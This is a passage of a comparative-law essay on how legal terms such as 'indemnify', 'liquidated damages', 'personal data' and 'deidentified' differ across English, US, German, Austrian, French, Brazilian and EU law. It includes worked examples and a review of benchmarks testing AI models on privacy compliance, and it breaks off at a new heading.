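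In *Wood v Capita* (2017), the outcome depended on what triggered an indemnity. The sellers of an insurance company had promised to indemnify the buyer, Capita, against losses from the mis-selling of insurance. An internal investigation uncovered mis-selling, but no customer had complained to the regulator. The clause contained two lists of losses, followed by a condition about claims or complaints registered with the regulator. Capita argued that the condition applied only to the second list. The UK Supreme Court applied it to both, so the indemnity did not cover the loss. A translator who splits such a sentence in two to make it easier to read could decide which losses the condition applies to without noticing.

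It is less clear whether an indemnity covers loss that the protected party caused by its own negligence. Haynes Boone's *Update on contractual indemnities under English law* reports that in *PA(GI) v Cigna* (2023) the Commercial Court held that an indemnity covered such loss, although the contract did not mention negligence. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) points to earlier cases that reached the opposite result and advises parties to state expressly whether the indemnity covers negligence.

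The wording also determines how closely the loss must be linked to the event. In *Campbell v Conoco*, the Court of Appeal treated "as a result of", "arising out of" and "in connection with" as increasingly wide. A translation that uses one phrase for all three narrows or widens the promise. Public policy also limits recovery. The supermarket chain Safeway, for example, could not reclaim a competition fine from the directors and employees whose conduct had led to it.

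### Remoteness and mitigation

In England, a claimant ordinarily can't recover damages for breach of contract if the loss is too remote under *Hadley v Baxendale*, or if it could reasonably have avoided the loss (the "duty to mitigate"). The courts haven't settled whether these rules also limit claims under an indemnity.

On one view, it does not matter whether a loss covered by an indemnity was foreseeable or avoidable. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, explains that lawyers often regard a claim under an indemnity as a claim for a debt. A person who claims a debt asks for the money the other party promised rather than compensation for a wrong, so these questions do not arise.

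Fenwick Elliott accepts this for true debts, such as an indemnity for a specified sum, but not for every indemnity. In *The Eurus* (1998), Lord Justice Staughton distinguished two uses of the word. It may mean damages for a wrong, with the usual limits, or all loss from a specified cause, foreseeable or not. Which meaning the parties intended is a question of interpretation. Staughton's distinction seems the better guide for the common promise to cover "all losses", because that promise has no fixed amount to make the claim look like a debt.

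Words that seem to widen an indemnity can limit it. In *Capita v RFIB* (2015), the seller had promised to cover liabilities "arising directly or indirectly" from certain services. The Court of Appeal read this as referring to the two limbs of *Hadley*, so the buyer could recover second-limb loss but nothing more remote. Osborne Clarke therefore suggests "arising out of or in connection with" for a party that wants wider cover. Whether the remoteness rule applies to an English indemnity depends on the particular clause, so a chatbot that says indemnities are subject to the rule, or free of it, is wrong to state either as a general rule.

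A warranty claim can produce a higher award than an indemnity. Hill Dickinson's *Indemnity versus warranty claims* (2025) describes *Learning Curve v Lewis*, in which the High Court allowed the buyer of a company to claim for breach of warranty even though a specific indemnity also applied.

### "Defend" and "hold harmless" in England and the United States

American-style contracts often require one party to "defend, indemnify and hold harmless" the other. A reader may take the three verbs for synonyms, as the words in many legal doublets are.

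The word "defend" in an English indemnity has had little effect. In *Codemasters*, one party argued that it obliged the protected party to hand over the conduct of its defence. The court disagreed and held that, at most, the protected party might be able to ask the other party to take over. "Hold harmless" can have more effect. In *Deepak Fertilisers v Davy McKee*, the court found that a promise to indemnify and hold harmless included an implied promise not to sue. A customer who gives a supplier such a promise about a loss therefore can't sue the supplier for any part of the loss that the customer later attributes to the supplier's negligence.

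"Hold harmless" may also affect when a party must perform. On one view, which the judge in *Durley House v Firmdale Hotels* described but did not have to decide, a party that promises to hold another harmless must prevent the loss, so reimbursing the other party afterwards would be too late.

American states disagree about whether "hold harmless" adds anything to "indemnify", according to Akin Gump's *What Does “Defend, Indemnify and Hold Harmless” Mean?* (2020). In Ohio, Colorado, Louisiana and Delaware, it adds nothing. A California court, in *Queen Villas Homeowners Association v TCB Property Management*, distinguished the two, comparing the right to indemnity to a sword and treating "hold harmless" as protection from claims by the party that made the promise. A third, minority view is that "indemnify" covers only losses that have occurred, while "hold harmless" also covers potential liabilities.

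The states also differ on the duty to defend. Most treat it as separate from the duty to indemnify. It begins when a third party files a claim, whatever the merits, while the duty to indemnify begins with a judgment. But in California and Oklahoma, by statute, a plain promise to indemnify includes a duty to defend if the protected party requests a defence and the contract does not indicate otherwise. A New York appeals court held that a defendant that was not an insurer had no duty to defend beyond its duty to indemnify. A company that promises only to "indemnify" its customer can therefore have to defend the customer in California, while in England it would probably have to do so only if the contract said more.

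### Austrian and German promises to free a party from claims

Austrian contracts use the phrase *schad- und klaglos halten*, literally to keep someone free of damage and suit. The usual German term is *freistellen* (to release or free), with the noun *Freistellung*. Scholz-Berger, in *The Obligation to ‘Indemnify and Hold Harmless’ under Austrian Law*, uses the English phrase as the best translation of the Austrian one, but the Austrian promise has its own structure.

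No Austrian statute defines an indemnity clause. The Austrian Supreme Court usually applies section 1404 of the civil code, under which a person who promises to perform a debtor's obligation is liable to the debtor if the creditor makes a claim. The protected party can therefore enforce the promise as soon as a third party raises a claim that the clause covers, without paying first. It can't yet demand money, because the indemnifying party may choose how to remove the claim, for example by paying it or negotiating a settlement. Instead, the protected party asks the court for an order to indemnify. If the indemnifying party ignores the order, the court can authorise the protected party to have the claim dealt with at the indemnifying party's expense. A right to money normally arises only after the protected party has paid the third party.

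A third party's claim may be unfounded. Scholz-Berger argues that Austrian courts should then interpret the particular clause to decide whether the party that gave the indemnity must deal with the claim. The case for this duty is stronger if the promise covers a general risk rather than a few named liabilities, or if the party that gave it is closer to the source of the risk. For example, a supplier who designed a part knows more than the buyer about possible patent infringements. Where the duty exists, the supplier can't simply replace the buyer as defendant, but it typically has to provide a lawyer, join the proceedings in support of the buyer and bear the costs. Unless the contract provides otherwise, it must also give security in case the buyer loses. While the supplier does all this, the buyer can't enforce the indemnity.

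According to Taylor Wessing's *Indemnity claims in terms of delivery* (2018), German courts regard defence against unfounded claims as an essential part of a Freistellung, even when the clause does not mention it. An exception may apply if the parties' interests were untypical. In the leading decision, from December 2010, a buyer of door hinges had told the supplier about an existing industrial property right. The supplier delivered the hinges anyway and promised to indemnify the buyer, but stayed out of the case when the owner of the right sued the buyer. The Federal Court of Justice held that the supplier should have joined the proceedings and defended the buyer.

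It is not completely clear whether the duty to indemnify depends on fault. In the hinge case, the court said the supplier had to pay regardless of fault, and Taylor Wessing thinks the same should apply to other indemnities unless the clause mentions fault. In standard terms, however, a general no-fault indemnity against third-party rights is probably invalid. German law has no remoteness rule like the one in *Hadley*. Its statutory reduction for a claimant's own fault applies to damages, so it does not directly limit a demand for protection under an indemnity.

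Scholz-Berger draws on German decisions because Austrian courts and scholars have discussed these clauses much less, and says that the German debate is useful for Austria "at least to some extent". This use of foreign law is legitimate because it considers how far the German debate applies to Austria. An AI system that cites the hinge decision as the rule for an Austrian contract would skip that step.

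### The nearest French devices

French law has no single counterpart to the indemnity, although parties are free to write one. Contracts often use *garantir et tenir indemne*, "guarantee and keep unharmed", and a court would have to interpret the clause to decide whether it includes a defence. The ready-made institutions each cover part of the ground:

- **Garantie d'éviction:** a seller must protect the buyer against third parties who assert rights in the thing sold. Under article 1640 of the Civil Code, a buyer who loses a lawsuit without having called in the seller forfeits this protection if the seller proves that there were sufficient grounds to defeat the claim.
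- **Appel en garantie:** a defendant brings the party that must protect it into the same lawsuit. This is a procedure and presupposes a duty that comes from elsewhere.
- **Porte-fort:** under article 1204, a person promises that a third party will do something and owes damages if the third party doesn't. The promise concerns the third party's conduct, whereas an indemnity concerns the protected party's losses.

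For a patent claim over a purchased part, the *garantie d'éviction* is the closest of the three to an indemnity, but it applies only to sales, so it would be a poor general translation of "indemnity". The obvious verb, *indemniser*, is no better, because it means "to compensate".

### When "indemnify" becomes "compensate"

Portuguese has the same problem. TransLegal's bilingual legal dictionary first translates *hold harmless* as *isentar de responsabilidade*, to exempt from liability. According to a comparative note in the entry, "indemnify and hold harmless" can be translated simply as *indenizar*. The note relies on the American lexicographer Bryan Garner, who wrote in 2011 that under the majority rule the longer phrase means only "indemnify".

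The note is sound on one point, since leaving out "hold harmless" changes nothing if Delaware law governs the contract. Under California law, the translation may drop the protection against claims by the party that gave the promise. Under English law, it may drop the implied promise not to sue and, on the unsettled view in *Durley House*, the duty to prevent loss. Garner's rule is about American law, but the entry does not limit its advice to contracts under that law.

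*Indenizar* on its own is also a weak translation of "indemnify". It is the ordinary Brazilian verb for paying compensation, and article 944 of the Brazilian Civil Code measures *indenização* by the extent of the damage. A Brazilian supplier required to *indenizar* the buyer for patent claims will naturally think of a payment after the buyer has suffered a loss. If the buyer forwards a letter from a patent owner, the supplier may see no reason to act, although under a German *Freistellung* it should already be preparing a defence. Brazilian contracts can avoid some of this confusion by adding *manter indene* ("to keep unharmed").

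The effect of the mistake depends on which text binds the parties. If the English version prevails, a court will apply the governing law to "indemnify", and the translation has only misled its reader. If the parties signed the Portuguese version, their contract uses the word *indenizar*, and the buyer would have to persuade a court that the parties intended more than the word normally means.

### A patent claim against a caravan maker

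Scholz-Berger adapts the facts of the hinge case. A caravan maker buys a part from a new supplier, who promises to indemnify it against all claims for patent infringement. A former supplier then alleges that the part infringes its patent and threatens to sue the caravan maker. The new supplier does not dispute the promise, but considers the claim unfounded and therefore not its responsibility. Suppose also that the former supplier demands 300,000 euros, and that the caravan maker and the new supplier negotiated the indemnity clause individually.

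Under German law, the supplier has misunderstood its duty, which applies even if the claim is unfounded. The supplier must examine the claim, negotiate with the patent owner and, if the case goes to court, relieve the caravan maker of the dispute. The caravan maker has to pass on the claim with all relevant documents and give the supplier a reasonable time to act. If the supplier still does nothing, the caravan maker may pay the 300,000 euros and claim the sum from the supplier as damages, which do require fault under German law. The supplier can then no longer argue that the claim was unfounded or that the caravan maker should have fought it better.

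An English court would start with the words of the clause. "Indemnify" alone does not oblige the supplier to run the defence, so the caravan maker would normally hire its own lawyers and claim from the supplier afterwards. If the court took "claims for patent infringement" to mean only actual infringements, the caravan maker would have to prove that the part infringed the patent. If the court took the words to include allegations, a reasonable settlement would probably be enough for the caravan maker to recover.

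If the caravan maker has paid and evidence then emerges that the part never infringed the patent, the German claim for 300,000 euros survives. The English claim may fail completely, depending on how the court reads four words. The Austrian result would resemble the German one if the caravan maker had given the supplier a proper opportunity to deal with the patent owner's claim. If it had not, Scholz-Berger would require proof that the patent owner was right.

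"Indemnify" is an acceptable translation of *freistellen*, but it could lead an English supplier to wait for a demand for payment when German law required it to act. English contracts usually cover this in a separate clause on the conduct of claims, so a person or AI system that reviews only the indemnity will miss it.

### The English penalty rule after *Cavendish*

Parties can also agree in advance on the sum that one of them will pay for a breach. English lawyers call this sum liquidated damages if it is enforceable and a penalty if it is not, whatever the contract calls it.

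*Dunlop v New Garage* (1915) was the leading authority for a century. A garage had agreed to pay £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price, and the House of Lords upheld the clause. Lord Dunedin offered four tests, the first of which was whether the sum was extravagant compared with the greatest provable loss. Later courts treated the tests almost as a statute and asked whether the sum was a "genuine pre-estimate" of loss.

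The UK Supreme Court replaced that question in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Mr Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in the largest advertising group in the Middle East and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and the buyer could acquire his remaining shares without paying for goodwill. He broke it and argued that both terms were penalties because they bore no relation to the buyer's loss.

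The UK Supreme Court upheld them. A term is now a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the other side perform. That interest may go beyond compensation. The buyer needed Mr Makdessi's loyalty to protect the goodwill it had paid for, and the two sides, both with experienced lawyers, were the best judges of what that was worth. In a second appeal decided in the same judgment, the court held that a driver who had overstayed a two-hour limit in a retail car park by almost an hour had to pay the £85 charge. The charge was not an estimate of anyone's loss, but the landowners had an interest in keeping spaces free and the operator had an interest in funding the scheme.

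An English court judges an agreed damages clause as of the date of the contract. If the clause is a penalty, the court cannot reduce the sum to a fair one, and the innocent party receives only ordinary damages. The penalty rule applies only to sums payable on breach. It can apply when a contract obliges a customer to do something and fixes a sum for failing to do it, but not when the contract merely lets the customer choose between doing it and paying. Courts look at the substance of the clause as well as its form to decide whether the rule applies.

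### Disagreement among common law jurisdictions

Australian law no longer requires a breach. In *Andrews v ANZ* (2012), a case about bank charges, the High Court of Australia held that courts can relieve a party from a payment that falls due when some other term is not met, whether or not that is a breach. The party then pays only what is needed to compensate the other side. The judges in *Cavendish* declined to follow this approach.

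Singapore has kept the requirement of a breach but rejected the new English test. In *Denka Advantech Pte Ltd and another v Seraya Energy Pte Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal restored *Dunlop* as the leading case. Debevoise (2021) summarises the result as a refusal to adopt the wider legitimate interest standard. Australia and Singapore inherited the penalty rule from England, and lawyers in all three countries still use the same vocabulary for it.

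Even a warning about concept mismatch can overlook differences between common law jurisdictions. In *When Legal Terminology is Correct But the Answer is Still Wrong*, a sponsored article published on the website Artificial Lawyer in May 2026, TransLegal chief executive Michael Krallmann argues that AI systems match "liquidated damages" with civil law penalty clauses although the legal effects differ. He then says that courts in all common law jurisdictions enforce an agreed sum only if it is a "genuine pre-estimate of loss". This is close to the law in Singapore, but it has not been the law in England since 2015.

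The article's main point is correct, and the slip supports it. The mismatch is between two common law jurisdictions that share a language, and "liquidated damages" is the right term in both. Krallmann does not test an AI system, and his company sells the human-curated data he recommends as the remedy. Such data can help only if someone has labelled each rule with its jurisdiction and date. A system that retrieved his article to answer a question about an English contract could repeat the outdated legal test and cite a recent source for it.

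### Agreed sums in French and German law

A French *clause pénale* is an ordinary, valid contract term, but its dictionary translation, "penalty clause", may lead an English lawyer to think it is unenforceable. Translating "liquidated damages" as *clause pénale* raises the opposite problem. Hiez (2026) quotes a decision that an agreed lump-sum estimate of a cooperative's future loss is a *clause pénale*. A careful estimate, which would help make the clause enforceable in Singapore, therefore does not take it outside the French rules.

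Those rules are now in article 1231-5 of the Civil Code, translated into English in French Business Law's *Article 1231-5 of the French Civil Code*. The judge must in principle award exactly the agreed sum. If it is "manifestly excessive or derisory", the judge may lower or raise it, even if neither party asks. The judge may also reduce it in proportion to the benefit of partial performance. The parties can't contract out of these powers. The creditor must first give the debtor notice, unless the failure to perform is definitive.

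Older sources can also mislead. The French provision, now article 1231-5, was article 1152 until 2016, and *Cavendish* uses the old number. The historical texts on Criminocorpus show that in 1804 the article held the parties to the agreed sum, and that in 1975 Parliament added the power to change a manifestly excessive or derisory sum. Luxembourg still uses the number 1152 for its own rule on the *clause pénale*, according to its Chambre des Métiers, the chamber of skilled trades. An answer that cites article 1231-5 for a Luxembourg contract would therefore cite the wrong country's code, even though the term is right and the rule is similar.

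The German *Vertragsstrafe* (contractual penalty) is also valid in principle. Under section 343 of the Civil Code (BGB), a court can reduce a disproportionately high penalty to an appropriate amount, but only if the debtor applies for it and has not yet paid. The court must consider every legitimate interest of the creditor, not just financial ones. This resembles the test in *Cavendish*, but an English court would refuse to enforce an excessive sum altogether instead of reducing it.

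In the German provisions reproduced by the University of Mannheim, section 343 of the Civil Code (BGB) lets a court reduce an excessive contractual penalty, but section 348 of the Commercial Code (HGB) excludes the reduction when a merchant promised the penalty in the course of business. An AI system that finds only the first provision will wrongly tell a German company that a court can reduce such a penalty. It can also make the opposite error by applying section 348 too broadly. In *Vertragsstrafe im Wohnungseigentum wegen Bauzeitüberschreitung bei Ausübung eines Ausbaurechts* (2025), the Federal Court of Justice held that section 348 does not apply to penalties for late building work under the rules of a condominium, so a court can reduce them.

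Merchants have other defences. In extreme cases, German courts can still cut a penalty on grounds of good faith. They also review standard terms, and Forum Verlag's *Wirksame Vereinbarung von Vertragsstrafen* (2021) warns that a penalty in a construction contract may be void if it has no absolute upper limit. Under section 341, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 4. Earnest, contractual penalty*, a creditor who accepts late performance can lose the penalty for lateness by not reserving the right to it on acceptance. German law lets a creditor claim damages beyond the penalty, whereas in England the innocent party can normally recover only the liquidated damages for that breach.

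### One agreed sum under four laws

Suppose a distributor promises a manufacturer not to sell to unauthorised shops and agrees to pay 600,000 euros if it does. It breaks the promise, and the manufacturer can prove a loss of 100,000 euros. When the parties signed, the greatest loss anyone could have expected to prove was 150,000 euros. The manufacturer had a legitimate interest in keeping its sales network intact, and 600,000 euros is not out of all proportion to that interest. The distributor has not yet paid.

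| Governing law | How the court treats the agreed sum | Manufacturer receives (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| England | Enforces it because of the wider legitimate interest | 600,000 |
| Singapore | Refuses to enforce it because it far exceeds the greatest provable loss | 100,000 |
| France | May reduce it if it is manifestly excessive, but not below the actual loss | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Germany, distributor is a merchant and negotiated the clause | Can't reduce it under section 343 | 600,000 |
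| Germany, distributor is not a merchant | May reduce it to an appropriate amount if the distributor applies | up to 600,000 |
| Germany, clause is void as a standard term | Applies the ordinary rules on damages | 100,000 |

English and Singaporean law differ the most, although lawyers in both countries would describe the clause in the same words. English and German law reach the same figure in the merchant's case, but for unrelated reasons. If the manufacturer's interest had been weaker, the English court might have awarded only 100,000 euros, while the merchant would still owe 600,000 under German law in all but extreme cases. An AI reviewer that had concluded from the original facts that English and German law agree would then be wrong by 500,000 euros.

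## Regulatory definitions that share a name

The parties to a contract can define "consequential loss" or specify what a duty to indemnify includes, but they cannot change what a term in a statute means. If the law treats a customer file as personal data, the file is personal data even if the contract calls it anonymous. The parties can choose the governing law of their contract but not which data protection law applies, and two or three such laws may apply to the same file at once.

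A statutory definition often decides whether any of the other rules apply. For example, a company whose data falls outside a privacy law's definition of personal data does not have to give privacy notices, delete data on request or report leaks. An error about such a definition can leave a company unaware of every duty that depends on it, whereas an error about a contract term usually changes an amount of money. These definitions are easy to confuse in data protection because the European Union, California and the US federal health rules all exempt data that no longer points to a person, but use similar words for different tests.

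### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. A company does this when it replaces names with numbers and stores the list that links them separately and securely. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which does not relate to an identifiable person. The regulation explains this only in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles.

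A person can be identifiable without a name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The guidelines define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. In one example, an advertising company receives no names or email addresses from websites, only pseudonyms derived from visitors' devices. The company uses the pseudonyms to choose advertisements for each visitor, so the visitors are identifiable to it. Data can be anonymous even if some risk of identification remains, as long as that risk is insignificant in reality.

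### *EDPS v SRB*

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025, in a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code that only the SRB could link to a name.

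The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. After five complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to tell people who would receive their data. The EU's General Court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court held that "personal data" must have the same meaning there as in the GDPR. The judgment, which the legal research service Lexploria reproduces, gives different answers for the two organisations:

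- **The SRB:** the comments remained personal data because the SRB could still link them to their authors.
- **Deloitte:** the comments might not be personal data, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the safeguards nor identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking.
- **Later recipients:** if Deloitte passed the comments to someone who might reasonably be able to identify the authors, the data would be personal for that transfer and for the recipient's use of it.
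- **The duty to inform:** the SRB's own position at the time of collection was decisive, so it had to disclose the transfer whatever Deloitte could or could not do.

The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. The summary "pseudonymised data is not always personal data" is correct, but it doesn't help the company that holds the key for re-identifying people, because the data is still personal for that company.

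Under the EDPB's draft, whether a service provider holds personal data depends on whether its client can identify the people in the data. If a retailer sends records of customers it can identify to an agency for analysis on its behalf, the records are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency can't identify anyone. The EDPB derives this rule from the purpose of the GDPR and has adopted the text only for public consultation, so a court might disagree.

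### The proposed change to the EU definition

The European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could. The second part goes further than the Court did in *EDPS v SRB*.

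The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. They wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also opposed letting the Commission decide which data is no longer personal after pseudonymisation. The member states, acting through the Council, sided with them and agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) explains that the Council would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable.

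Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The proposal was still pending on 19 November 2026, when a coalition of organisations urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The existing definition therefore remains the law. An AI system that finds the Commission's proposal may present it as the current text, a mistake that would favour a company hoping to fall outside the GDPR.

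### "Deidentified" information in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) regulates "personal information" about consumers and excludes information that is "deidentified". A European reader will naturally take this to mean anonymous. Like the EU test, the Californian one asks whether someone could reasonably link the information to a person, but it also depends on how the business behaves. Since 2023, according to WLF (2022), the Washington Legal Foundation, a business has had to meet three conditions:

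- It takes reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating the information with a consumer or household.
- It commits publicly to keeping the information deidentified and not trying to reidentify it.
- It binds recipients to the same restrictions by contract.

A company that has made its data anonymous by EU standards can't rely on California's exclusion for deidentified data if it never made the required public commitment. The exclusion also requires a contract with recipients, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on reidentification as a legal prohibition. It accepts such terms only as a complement to technical measures, since the parties can revise or ignore them.

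*Tomato, To-Ma-Toe*, an article in the National Law Review, correctly says that Californian deidentification is not the same as anonymisation under the GDPR. But it describes the four conditions for deidentification that California replaced in 2023, and it relies on an older EU opinion that anonymisation must prevent identification irreversibly, which the EDPB's draft now updates. An AI system could repeat these outdated tests, just as it could repeat the outdated test in Krallmann's article on liquidated damages.

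"Deidentified" has a second meaning within the CCPA for patient information, based on the methods in federal health privacy law. Section 1798.148, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), prohibits anyone from reidentifying this information except for listed purposes, such as treatment and payment. A business that sells or discloses the information must also state whether it used the federal methods.

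### The federal routes for health data

Those methods belong to the rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle patient data for them. It offers two routes to de-identification:

- **Safe Harbor:** the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and email addresses, and has no actual knowledge that anyone could identify a patient from the rest.
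- **Expert Determination:** a qualified expert finds that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is very small, and documents the analysis.

The GDPR has no counterpart to HIPAA's Safe Harbor checklist. HIPAA also lets a hospital attach a random code to each de-identified record and keep the key, so it can identify the patient later. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation, and the records remain personal data for the hospital.

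### A customer file with hashed email addresses

Suppose a company in Munich sells running shoes online to customers in Germany and California, and is large enough to be covered by the CCPA. It prepares a customer file for an agency that will look for buying patterns on the company's instructions. The company removes names and street addresses and replaces each email address with a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the address with a public formula. Each row also lists the customer's purchases, and the company keeps its original database. An employee asks a compliance tool whether the file is still regulated now that the emails are hashed. The employee doesn't name a country, so the tool may assume one based on the language of the question.

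Nobody can run the formula backwards, but the same email address always produces the same hash, so anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. A single graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second. Adding a secret key to the formula stops outsiders from doing this, but the company that holds the key still can. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission have warned businesses since 2012 that hashing does not make data anonymous.

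HIPAA does not apply to a shoe company, so the table also includes a US pharmacy with a similar file about its patients and a university that receives the shoe company's file for its own research.

| Law and holder of the file | Is the file still regulated? | Duties missed after a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, shoe company | Yes, because it can link each hash to a customer | Have a legal basis; disclose recipients; answer access and deletion requests; report most data breaches within 72 hours |
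| GDPR, agency | Yes, on the EDPB's draft view, because it works for the shoe company | Sign a data processing contract; keep the file secure; tell the company about breaches |
| GDPR, university | Depends on whether it could match the hashes or identify customers in another way | Have its own legal basis; inform the customers, unless an exception applies |
| CCPA, shoe company | Yes, because a hash that recognises a consumer over time is an identifier | Give notice at collection; answer access and deletion requests; let consumers opt out if it sells the data or shares it for advertising |
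| HIPAA, pharmacy using Safe Harbor | Yes, because the code comes from information about the patient | Obtain the patient's authorisation or have another permitted reason before disclosing the file; notify patients of a breach |
| HIPAA, pharmacy using Expert Determination | No, if the expert finds a very small risk and the pharmacy keeps the hashing key secret | None |

The tool should tell the employee that both the GDPR and the CCPA still apply. A tool that checked only for readable email addresses, based on the Safe Harbor list, would wrongly classify the file as unregulated. It would also misapply HIPAA, since Safe Harbor does not allow a code derived from an email address. A tool that applied only half of the ruling in *EDPS v SRB* might also classify the file as unregulated because the agency has no key.

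The opposite error is less harmful. A tool that applied the EU definition to the pharmacy would classify a file as regulated for as long as the pharmacy can identify the patients. The pharmacy might then give up a disclosure that US law allows.

### Concepts that EU law defines for itself

A term in an EU regulation can also have a different meaning from the same word in a member state's law. EU law is written in 24 official languages, and drafters have to use words that often already carry a legal meaning in one or more countries. Unless a provision refers to national law, courts must normally give its terms a uniform meaning throughout the EU. The Court of Justice calls terms interpreted this way autonomous concepts.

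"Worker" has a broader meaning in EU law than in German labour law, which distinguishes an *Arbeitnehmer* (employee) from a *Beamter* (civil servant). The German text of the treaty provisions on free movement uses *Arbeitnehmer* for the EU concept. In *Lawrie-Blum* (1986), a German state had refused to admit a British woman to its training service for teachers, partly because trainees had the status of civil servants. The Court of Justice held that a trainee teacher was a worker, because EU law required only that a person work for someone else for a certain time, under that person's direction and for pay. A model that has learned from German employment judgments has probably seen *Arbeitnehmer* mostly in the narrower sense.

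The meaning of "worker" also varies within EU law. The Court said in *Martínez Sala* (1998) that it depends on the area of law, and some directives, such as the one on part-time work, refer to national definitions. An answer that applied the *Lawrie-Blum* definition to every EU employment rule would contain another concept mismatch.

The definition of "undertaking" can greatly affect a GDPR fine. For the most serious infringements, Article 83 of the GDPR allows a fine of up to 20 million euros or, for an undertaking, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that this maximum depends on the competition law meaning of the term. In competition law, an undertaking is any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form, and a parent company and its subsidiary can together form one undertaking.

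The English text of the GDPR uses "undertaking" in Article 83 and separately defines "enterprise" in Article 4(18) as a person or legal entity engaged in an economic activity. The German text uses *Unternehmen* for both, so a reader who looks up the term in the list of definitions, which is normally good practice, will find the wrong one. Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of 50 million euros forms one undertaking with a group whose turnover is 10 billion. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of the undertaking's turnover, whichever is higher, so here it is 400 million. A reader relying on the Article 4(18) definition would consider only the subsidiary, 4 per cent of whose turnover is 2 million, and conclude that the maximum is 20 million. A recital refers to competition law for the meaning of the term in Article 83.

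### *CILFIT* and diverging language versions

*CILFIT* (1982) is the leading statement on reading EU terms. Italian textile companies had objected to a health inspection fee on imported wool, and Italy's highest civil court asked when it had to refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Court replied that a court of last instance may decide the question itself if the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. It must first consider that all language versions are equally authentic and that interpretation involves comparing them. EU law has its own terminology even where the versions agree, and a legal concept need not mean the same in EU law as in national law.

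In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that a national court need not examine all two dozen language versions of a provision, but must take account of differences it knows about, especially if the parties have pointed them out.

*Stauder* (1969) shows how much a difference between language versions can matter. The Commission had allowed member states to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on welfare. Under the German and Dutch texts, buyers had to present a coupon with their name on it. The French and Italian texts required only an "individualised" coupon. Erich Stauder, who lived in Germany, objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper. The Court compared all four versions and chose the least burdensome reading that still served the scheme's purpose, so a coupon could refer to the buyer without naming him. An accurate English translation of the German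 text would have stated the wrong rule, even though the German text was authentic.

### Tests of models on regulatory questions

There is less evidence on AI systems here than for contracts and general law. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover privacy rules, but they do not measure whether a model confuses "deidentified" with "anonymous", or an EU concept with a national one. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark that applies the laws of China, California and Germany to aligned facts, is close to the design needed to measure this, but it covers contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, not data protection.

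*Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) reports the nearest result on moving from one privacy law to another. The researchers trained small language models to check data processing agreements against the GDPR. The best model scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the relevant cases and avoiding false alarms. On HIPAA material, the models scored only 0.54 to 0.59, which the paper attributes to differences in phrasing, terminology and regulatory intent. These models are far smaller than current chatbots, so the drop doesn't estimate chatbots' error rate, but it is a reason to test them in the same way.

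Retrieval does not reliably solve the problem. *PrivaCI-Bench* (February 2025) tested how well models judge compliance with several laws. Giving the models retrieved material generally produced the best results on HIPAA cases but noticeably lowered accuracy on cases under the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. Newer models may use retrieved rules better.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) scored models separately under several countries' privacy laws, including those of Brazil and Canada. On short pieces of app code, GPT-4o had the best combined score across the laws, at only about 0.40. The task requires understanding software as well as law, so a low score does not show that a model misunderstood a legal definition. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) compared ten models on professional exams in privacy and AI governance. A good exam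 result would show that a model knows the rules, but not whether it keeps two countries' rules apart when a question involves both.

Compliance staff also use models to draft documents. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) had models write data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral 8B produced highly complete documents however much context they received, while the other models did better with more context. The models always listed the identified risks, but some left out who the controllers and processors were. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor acts on its behalf. A reviewer who doesn't know who holds which role can't tell from whose perspective to decide whether the shoe company's file is personal data. The completeness score checked only that the required fields were present,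 so a document could score well even if it classified the hashed addresses as anonymous.

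## How machine translation chooses a legal term

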